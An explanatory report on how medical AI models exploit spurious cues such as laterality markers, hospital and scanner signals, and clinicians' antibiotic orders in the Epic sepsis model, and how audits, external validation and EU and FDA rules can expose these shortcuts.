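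They next generated counterfactual images, using a method called CycleGAN. One network, $G$, learns to turn negative radiographs into images that look like positive ones, and another, $F$, learns the reverse. Two further networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, which pushes $G$ and $F$ towards realistic results. An additional penalty discourages needless changes by requiring that a round trip restore the original image:

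$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect if COVID-19 appeared or disappeared. But they also added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

CycleGAN learns from the two collections of images without using the COVID-19 classifier, so its images show features that a classifier could use, which may include some that a given classifier ignores. When DeGrave and colleagues ran their classifiers on the altered images, the predictions reliably switched, so the alterations must have included most of the features that mattered to the classifiers. However, the lungs, markers and borders had all changed together, so this test could not show how much each contributed.

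To measure the effect of the laterality markers alone, the researchers swapped them between one COVID-19-positive and one negative radiograph and ran the network again. Pasting anything into an image might change the output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. They measured the effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted probability of COVID-19 to the predicted probability of its absence. The marker from the positive image raised the negative image's log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The marker from the negative image lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

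The p-value for each swap was $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of random swaps and $r$ is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. For the positive image it was 0.000999, so none of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. For the negative image it was 0.005, so four did. These results come from a single pair of images, so they show that a marker can outweigh the rest of the evidence, but not how often it does.

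A similar experiment tested the effect of the patient's position. Shoulders tended to appear at the very top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than almost all random patches did. The saliency map highlighted the shoulders only after the move.

### When a shortcut works at the next hospital

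The drop in performance on outside data had revealed a problem, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that such a test can also miss shortcuts, because some of them work at the new hospital too. The difference in shoulder position was present in both of their datasets, so relying on it would improve a network's performance on either. They also trained networks to predict the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam from the radiograph, and these predictions remained accurate on outside images. If more men than women test positive in both places, a COVID-19 model can improve its predictions by recognising men, without detecting any sign of disease.

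The paper concludes that only a minority of its models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because half of that performance disappeared on outside data and shortcuts that also work on that data must account for some of the rest. The reasoning seems sound, though the paper does not measure how much those shortcuts contributed.

In the scanner example, testing at the second hospital revealed the tag rule because tags there were unrelated to disease. Suppose a third hospital, like the first, scans its most serious cases on a machine that prints tags, so that tags appear on 90% of sick patients' images and 10% of healthy patients' images. The tag rule would be right 90% of the time there, and the lesion rule 80%. Anyone who validated the model only at the third hospital would approve it.

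Clinical routine can create spurious correlations almost everywhere. Staff usually take chest radiographs with the beam passing from back to front, but use the opposite direction, called anteroposterior (AP), for patients too ill to get into position. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published model designs on images from 25 British hospitals. In their training data, 83% of COVID-19-positive images were AP, compared with 65% of negative ones.

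The best of the ten models had an AUROC of 0.75 on new patients from the training hospitals and 0.78 at a hospital in Leeds that had supplied no training data. By these two numbers, it had passed external validation. But its false positives were more common among AP (front-to-back) images, and saliency maps highlighted heart borders, tubes, monitor wires and annotations. Its AUROC fell to 0.71 at a hospital in Granada, where every image was taken from back to front. The model could not use the direction of the image as a cue there, which could have contributed to the decline. Different definitions of a positive case could also have contributed, since the Granada hospital required a positive test within 24 hours of the scan, while the British data allowed several weeks.

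Harkness and colleagues cropped images to the lungs for their three best models, and scores in Leeds became slightly worse. The cropped version of the best model made more false positive errors on AP images and misclassified 51% of patients with other kinds of pneumonia, compared with 40% for the original. Cropping removes the markers and most annotations, but tubes and signs of general frailty, such as low bone density, remain visible.

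Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also cropped their images in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, but their network's AUROC still fell from 1.00 on familiar sources to 0.38 on unfamiliar ones. A value below 0.5 means that the network tended to rank patients in the wrong order. This could happen if some feature of the German COVID-19 images used in training appeared more often in the unfamiliar pneumonia images than in the unfamiliar COVID-19 images. When both classes came from the Valencia region, the AUROC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones.

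The researchers also found that the model trained on Spanish COVID-19 images was 88% accurate on COVID-19 patients in Arkansas, while the one trained on German images was 68% accurate. The network may have learned more about the disease from the Spanish images, or, as the researchers suspect, the Spanish and American images may have shared an irrelevant feature. Further training on 160 images from new sources improved the scores on those sources, but the saliency maps the researchers made to find out why were inconclusive.

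An external test is therefore most informative when the suspected association is absent at the new site, or reversed.

### Recognising the hospital and the scanner

Two years before the COVID-19 audit, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a broader cue, the hospital itself. They used 158,323 chest radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

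A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. The network did better on the combined images than on either hospital's images alone because the combined set includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals, which are easy to get right.

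The size of this effect follows from the numbers of images. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. In a random pair with one image from each group, the pneumonia patient is at Mount Sinai and the other at the NIH about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both patients are at the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any lungs, should therefore have an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

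Researchers trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Maps of the evidence, which divided each image into 49 regions, showed that many regions contributed to the prediction. Laterality labels were among the most influential features.

Zech and colleagues tested whether a network that can recognise a hospital uses this ability to diagnose pneumonia. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. In one set the rate was 5% at both hospitals, and in the others it was much higher at one than at the other. Networks trained on the unequal sets scored higher on new patients from the same two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. The networks differed only in how the sick patients in their training sets were divided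 between the hospitals, so this is strong evidence that they exploited the difference between hospitals.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) reached a similar finding by changing the test data instead. Their networks could identify the scanner model from a hip radiograph with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC for detecting fractures was 0.78 on an ordinary test set. It fell to 0.67 when patients with and without fractures were matched on traits such as age, and to 0.52, roughly chance, when they were also matched on hospital variables, including the scanner.

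Some of the traits that Badgeley and colleagues balanced are legitimate evidence of a fracture. Older people, for example, break their hips more often. But the doctor already knows the patient's age, and a model that infers it from the image and reports a higher risk would lead her to count age twice.

### Cues without a location

The effects of a scanner can spread over a whole image, whereas a marker occupies a small part of it. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for two such scanner effects, contrast and sharpness. Both vary with the equipment, its settings and the software that processes the image. They are hard to remove because signs of disease also consist of differences in contrast and fine detail.

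Zhang and colleagues randomly divided 46,894 chest radiographs that showed no disease into two groups, altered the sharpness of one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because none of the images showed disease, the network could learn only the difference in sharpness. They trained a second network in the same way for contrast, and called the two networks "shortcut detectives".

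Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 radiographs from a Michigan health system, which had collected its positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same months. The detectives scored close to 0.5 on the original images, where sharpness and contrast should be unrelated to the disease, and 1.00 after Zhang and colleagues altered the sharpness or contrast of the positive images.

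On COVIDx, a widely used public collection, the sharpness detective separated COVID-19 patients from others with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detective with 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three other collections, curated by medical professionals, their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on COVIDx images, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A model trained on the Michigan images scored 0.78 on those images and 0.75 to 0.79 on other collections, so it was much the better model despite its lower test score.

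The detectives can check a dataset for cues before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They detect only the cues they were designed to find, and *UNMASK* stresses that the presence of a cue does not prove that a model relies on it.

Sometimes nobody can identify the cue a model uses. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. On radiographs, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although medical experts cannot see race in these images. Possible explanations such as body mass index, breast density and the diseases present each predicted race poorly. The networks still succeeded when the researchers cropped the images, added noise or filtered out much of the detail, so the information was not confined to one part of the body or one level of detail.

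If a disease is more common in one racial group in the training data, a diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut, just as the networks studied by Zech and colleagues used the hospital an image came from. Nobody has located the image features that reveal race, so a radiologist cannot crop them out or recognize them on a saliency map.

### Shortcuts in pretrained models

The models described so far learned from images with diagnostic labels. Many newer systems start with a network pretrained on a large collection of images, often without such labels, to represent similar images by similar vectors. Developers then add a small classifier for their own task. If the pretrained network groups images by an irrelevant feature, every classifier built on it can end up relying on that feature.

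Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images, by building a COVID-19 classifier on its representation. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified all of the NIH images correctly, but labelled 40% of the negative images from the online collection of COVID-19 cases as positive.

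To see why, they examined which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. If $\phi_m(x)$ is the $m$th number in the representation of image $x$, the similarity of two images can be written as

$$s(x,x') = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x') \approx \sum_i \sum_j R_{ij}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the share that comes from pixel $i$ of one image together with pixel $j$ of the other. For a simple network in which each $\phi_m$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w_{mi}$, the shares are exact:

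$$R_{ij} = \sum_m (w_{mi}\,x_i)(w_{mj}\,x'_j)$$

BiLRP, the method Kauffmann and colleagues used, passes each number in a deep network's representation of an image back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the pixels that contributed to it. It does this for two images, then multiplies the shares from one by the shares from the other. The result is usually drawn as lines that connect parts of one image to parts of the other.

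In the scanner example, two sick patients with tags both have the representation (10, 1). Their similarity before scaling is 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101, with 100 coming from the tags and 1 from the lesions. The model correctly represents the patients as similar, but about 99% of that similarity is unrelated to their disease.

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to trace the similarity PubMedCLIP found between pairs of COVID-19 patients to text on both images. Negative images in the online collection often had such text too, which would explain the false alarms. The analysis needed no diagnostic labels or record of where the images came from. However, the researchers had deliberately combined images from two sources, as in the datasets used for the COVID-19 models, so they had good reason to expect a shortcut.

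Kauffmann and colleagues found similar behaviour in general-purpose networks. CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, compared images of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photographs. When the researchers added that logo to every truck image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the trucks themselves, but in photographs of fish all three networks responded to the people holding the fish. Because the networks differed on the trucks, the researchers attribute much of the problem to how each was trained. For example, reading text helps with matching captions, so CLIP learned to give text a lot of weight.

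Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked inside another pretrained medical network. One task was to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so the drain tends to appear in images taken after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the drain will do worst on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. In an earlier audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a model had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

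Pedersen and colleagues left MedCLIP unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called linear probes, at successive depths. Each probe used the network's internal values at that depth to predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They measured a probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence was low for all patients through the first 13 blocks of the network, then rose most for patients with a collapsed lung. Among patients without one, it was higher for those with drains. This is consistent with experiments on artificial data, in which cues confined to one place, such as a red square, affected confidence only in later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected it earlier.

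The evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains is weaker than in the earlier audit. The final probe's AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. Both groups contain patients with and without collapsed lungs, and the presence of a drain cannot help to rank patients who all have one. A better test would compare untreated patients who have a collapsed lung with patients who have a drain for another reason. The drain labels were also unreliable. The researchers looked at five images without a collapsed lung that an automatic system had labelled as having no drain, and three showed a drain.

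### A signal that radiologists had missed

A model that departs from expert judgement may have found something real. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) gives an example. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their knees as equally damaged. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, or from something inside it that the standard grades miss.

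Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from knee radiographs, rather than to reproduce radiologists' grades. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The radiographs therefore seem to contain signs of painful damage that the standard grades leave out.

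To judge whether the signal is medical, it is better to check how well the predictions rank patients by pain within each racial group than how much of the racial gap in pain they explain. The findings of Gichoya and colleagues suggest that a network might infer a patient's race from the radiograph and predict more pain for Black patients, which would shrink the unexplained gap without revealing anything about knees. But a network that did only this would give patients of the same race much the same score, so it could not rank them by pain.

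The training label made the discovery possible, because a network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would not be expected to learn a sign that radiologists ignore.

### How the shortcuts came to light

Explanation methods played very different parts in these audits.

| Audit | Feature | Main evidence | Part played by explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | Laterality markers, patient position | Outside data, then direct tests | Suggested which features to test |
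| Zech and colleagues | Hospital | Scores by hospital, altered training sets | Showed where some of the evidence lay |
| Badgeley and colleagues | Scanner and other recorded variables | Balanced test sets | Not needed for the main result |
| Zhang and colleagues | Contrast, sharpness | Purpose-built detectives | None |
| Harkness and colleagues | Beam direction, medical devices | Errors by beam direction | Raised suspicion of devices and annotations |
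| Kauffmann and colleagues | Text on the image | Decomposed similarity scores | Identified the feature |

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their audit supports the narrower claim that these methods can help locate a shortcut researchers already suspect. They had reason to suspect one from the data sources and the poor results on outside images. They then used saliency maps to find the markers, and the swaps confirmed that the markers affected the predictions. A marker is also an easy case for a saliency map because it is small, lies outside the lungs and is not a sign of disease. Zhang and colleagues point out that explanations of a trained model cannot be used to find contrast or sharpness cues in a dataset before training. Even after training, a map that highlights the lungs does not show whether the model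 responded to disease or contrast there. Planting a shortcut, such as a hospital tag, in the training images is an easier way to test whether explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects.

These audits cannot show how common shortcuts are. Researchers choose models that look suspicious, and an audit that finds a shortcut makes a clearer publication than one that finds nothing. The COVID-19 models were trained on data that was close to the worst possible. Zhang and colleagues offer a rare comparison, since only one of the four real COVID-19 collections they investigated had the shortcuts they were looking for. They tested for only two cues, though, and four collections are too few to generalise from.

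The published cases may not be representative of shortcuts in general, because most involve features that people can see or that hospitals record, such as letters, drains and scanner models. Badgeley and colleagues could balance their test set for the scanner only because the hospital had recorded which scanner took each image.

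## Observations of systems in use, and what regulators ask

Many of the best-known shortcuts were found in research models that never influenced a patient's care, including the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues audited. Evidence from systems in routine use is rarer. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) points out that companies usually keep these systems proprietary, so outsiders can document unequal results but seldom find the cause.

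The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-studied exception. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and the condition contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems makes the software in which many American hospitals keep their patient records. The model uses these records to score each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, which Epic released in 2018.

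### An alarm that followed the doctors

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. When University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021 on nearly 40,000 admissions to their own hospital, they measured 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all admissions. Only 183 of the cases it caught were in patients whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

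Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. The developers had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's account, they had built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's performance came from scores produced after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 admissions to the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each admission, they looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which can indicate that a doctor suspects sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the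 formal criteria. They then took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times and compared the results.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

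Before the first order, when a warning would have been most useful, the model did no better than chance.

The usual evaluation of a sepsis model can count an alert as early even when the doctor has already ordered treatment. Suppose a nurse notices at 10:00 that a patient is confused, and the doctor immediately orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score crosses the alert threshold at 10:20. Laboratory results complete the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. An evaluation that uses all scores before 11:00 credits the model with a warning 40 minutes ahead, although the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert.

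Even a rule that ignores the patient's body can get a high score in this way. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that doctors order blood cultures for 45 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A rule that flags everyone with a culture order catches 90% of the sepsis patients and correctly passes over 90% of the rest. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of those two rates:

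$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 + 0.90) = 0.90$$

Before doctors place any orders, the rule gives every patient the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Reliance on doctors' orders may explain only part of the Epic model's decline, because prediction is also harder early in a hospital stay, when the record contains less. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders by the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Moving the cut-off from the formal criteria to the first order lowered the baseline's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51 and the Epic model's from 0.62 to 0.47. If the baseline's drop of 0.09 reflects how much harder early prediction is, orders are left to explain only about 0.06 of the Epic model's drop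 of 0.15. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, states that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion and not physiology, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. The model still gave no useful warning before doctors acted.

An antibiotic order is connected with sepsis, but it is a spurious feature here because the model is supposed to warn doctors who do not yet suspect sepsis, and those doctors have not yet ordered antibiotics. The surgical ink around skin lesions had the same defect. Testing the model at another hospital would not expose its reliance on antibiotic orders, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found the problem by changing which moments they counted in the evaluation.

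A faithful explanation could have helped here, since "antibiotics ordered" is a named input that any doctor would understand. The first version was a logistic regression, which is simple enough to read as a list of weights. But it was proprietary, so outside researchers studied it mainly through its scores.

The Epic sepsis model performed unevenly at other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

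### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

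This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on doctors' orders. The new version is also harder to interpret than the old one, so the improvement did not come from a more transparent model. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version, while 95 had moved to the new one.

The label still depends on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if somebody had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so untreated cases are missing from the data. The recorded onset may also be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians about eight real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset under the same definition. A warning two hours before that onset could therefore come after a doctor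 would already have started treatment.

A model with a good AUROC can also produce many false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at three hospitals around Boston without adjusting it to local data. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

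The two figures differ partly because the per-patient method scores patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and excludes any earlier false alarms. For the others, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays were usually much shorter, so there were fewer chances for a false alarm. Wong and colleagues also found lower values when they evaluated individual scores, but the drop was smaller, perhaps because their hospitals had adjusted the model to local data.

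### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm uses the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient will cost. Patients above the 97th percentile enter the programme automatically, and for the others above the 55th, their own doctor considers whether they should join.

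The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, whatever their race. If $R$ is the score and $Y$ the number of active chronic conditions, an unbiased score should satisfy

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

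The cause was the use of cost as the label. The American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because access to care is unequal. In this sample, Black patients averaged 1.90 chronic conditions and $8,442 in costs, compared with 1.20 conditions and $7,540 for White patients. That is roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits but nearly twice as many emergency visits. An algorithm that predicts cost correctly will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

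Feature attribution would not have revealed this fault. A faithful explanation of a low score might list few outpatient visits and low past spending, which are sensible predictors of future cost, but it would not show that cost was the wrong thing to predict. External validation against cost would also miss the fault if other hospitals spent less on Black patients too. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a measure of illness that the algorithm had not been built to predict.

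PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that retraining the algorithm to predict health reduced the bias by 84%. Like Amazon's hiring tool, the algorithm needed a better training label.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

Researchers discovered the sepsis and cost problems after the systems were in use. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a pneumonia project found a dangerous pattern before their models were used on any patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which patients were likely to die so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. One of the project's methods produced readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered the risk of death.

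Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, but 25% would die if sent home. The records show only the 5% death rate, so a model trained on them would recommend sending home the patients who most need a hospital bed. The model would also be accurate on new data from the same hospitals, or from others that treat asthma the same way.

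The project's neural networks were more accurate than its readable models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Nobody could read the networks, but the team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. The team knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but it could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned, so it chose logistic regression instead.

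Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of readable model, which they trained and tested on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the predicted risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. The function $g$ converts the average outcome to the scale on which these effects add up. Because the effects are added together, a doctor who sees that the curve for asthma points the wrong way can delete or redraw it.

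The model had an AUROC of 0.858 on these data, slightly better than the less readable methods in the comparison. It had learned the asthma pattern, and its curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too get faster and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk about the same work, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody had known because the rule learner had not found them.

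The model's readability helped only because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A false pattern that seemed reasonable could have gone unnoticed. Repairs can also be incomplete. For example, deleting the asthma term would not necessarily remove all the information about asthma, because the model's inputs also included wheezing.

### Cases outside medicine

Outside medicine, there is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026. Lawsuits and investigations report harmful results more often than they identify the feature responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminates against older people. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed as a collective action in May 2025, but did not decide whether the software discriminates or how it ranks people. In October 2025, American regulators opened an investigation into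 Tesla's driver-assistance system after reports that cars had run red lights. Such reports do not identify the visual cue that led a car to do so.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that its underwriting model had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A college's default rate may well predict repayment, but it describes other people's loans. Whether it is spurious depends on which of Bell and Wang's senses of the word one uses.

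### What EU law requires

Regulators can ask for an explanation, for evidence of how a system performs across different patients and hospitals, or for monitoring after release. The EU AI Act and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put different weight on these requests.

| | Explanation | Performance by subgroup and site | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for users of high-risk systems, and for affected people in some cases | Subgroup results "when appropriate"; data must suit the place of use | Required |
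| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Clear information for users, with no particular method required | Recommended | Plan recommended; binding only for some devices |

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and emergency patient triage, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment. In the 2024 text, those products include many medical devices.

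Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results and override it, and must stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether explanations help them do this.

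Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a patient whose radiograph was read by an ordinary diagnostic device would not have it. The article also does not require anyone to test whether the explanation is faithful, and even a faithful explanation could omit the kind of fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

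Other articles are more likely to expose a shortcut. Article 10 requires the data to be representative and to reflect the setting where the system will be used. Checking this could lead a developer to notice, for example, that all the sick patients came from one hospital. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

These duties are not yet in force. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

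Data protection law already provides a narrower right. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. That resembles a direct test, and could reveal reliance on a spurious feature if the company varied that feature.

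### What the FDA recommends

The FDA reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit, covering the whole life of a device. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report results for relevant subgroups of patients, describe how well the test data represent the patients and places where doctors will use the device, give users clear information, and plan how to monitor performance after release. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, although the agency can make monitoring a condition for particular devices.

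Separate results for each site would probably have exposed the hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. Exposing the Epic model's reliance on doctors' orders also requires separating scores from before and after clinicians acted. Subgroup results can also mislead if the label is wrong. The cost algorithm could have looked fair by race to anyone who compared its predictions only with actual costs.

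Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device can depend partly on explanation. Congress exempted some software that gives doctors recommendations, provided that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. An unfaithful explanation would not give the doctor the real basis to review.

### Monitoring after release

A model in use can change the data used to monitor it. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet a definition of sepsis that includes those orders. The alert then counts as correct, so the model's measured accuracy may rise even if its alerts don't help patients. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates stayed the same after the hospitals adopted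 the new version, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

Running the model silently avoids the problem. At the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, the new version calculated scores without showing them to staff, so it could not influence what doctors ordered. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions this way, but their hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

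Monitors also need to record what staff do with the alerts. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary, which attributes this partly to workload. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for a few hours to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. The model had not changed, so checking the software alone would have missed the decline.

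## Tests of language models and the reasons they give

The sepsis and cost algorithms took patients' records as numbers and codes, whereas a large language model takes ordinary text, such as a patient's message, and produces text in reply. It learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and developers then train it further to answer questions. Any aspect of the wording that accompanied certain answers during training can become a spurious feature. Examples are an anxious tone, typing errors, the order of the answer options, or a hint in the prompt (the text given to the model) that somebody thinks the answer is B. Sentence patterns can also become spurious features. If most training questions that began with a certain phrase had a common disease as the answer, a model might favour common diseases whenever that phrase appears.

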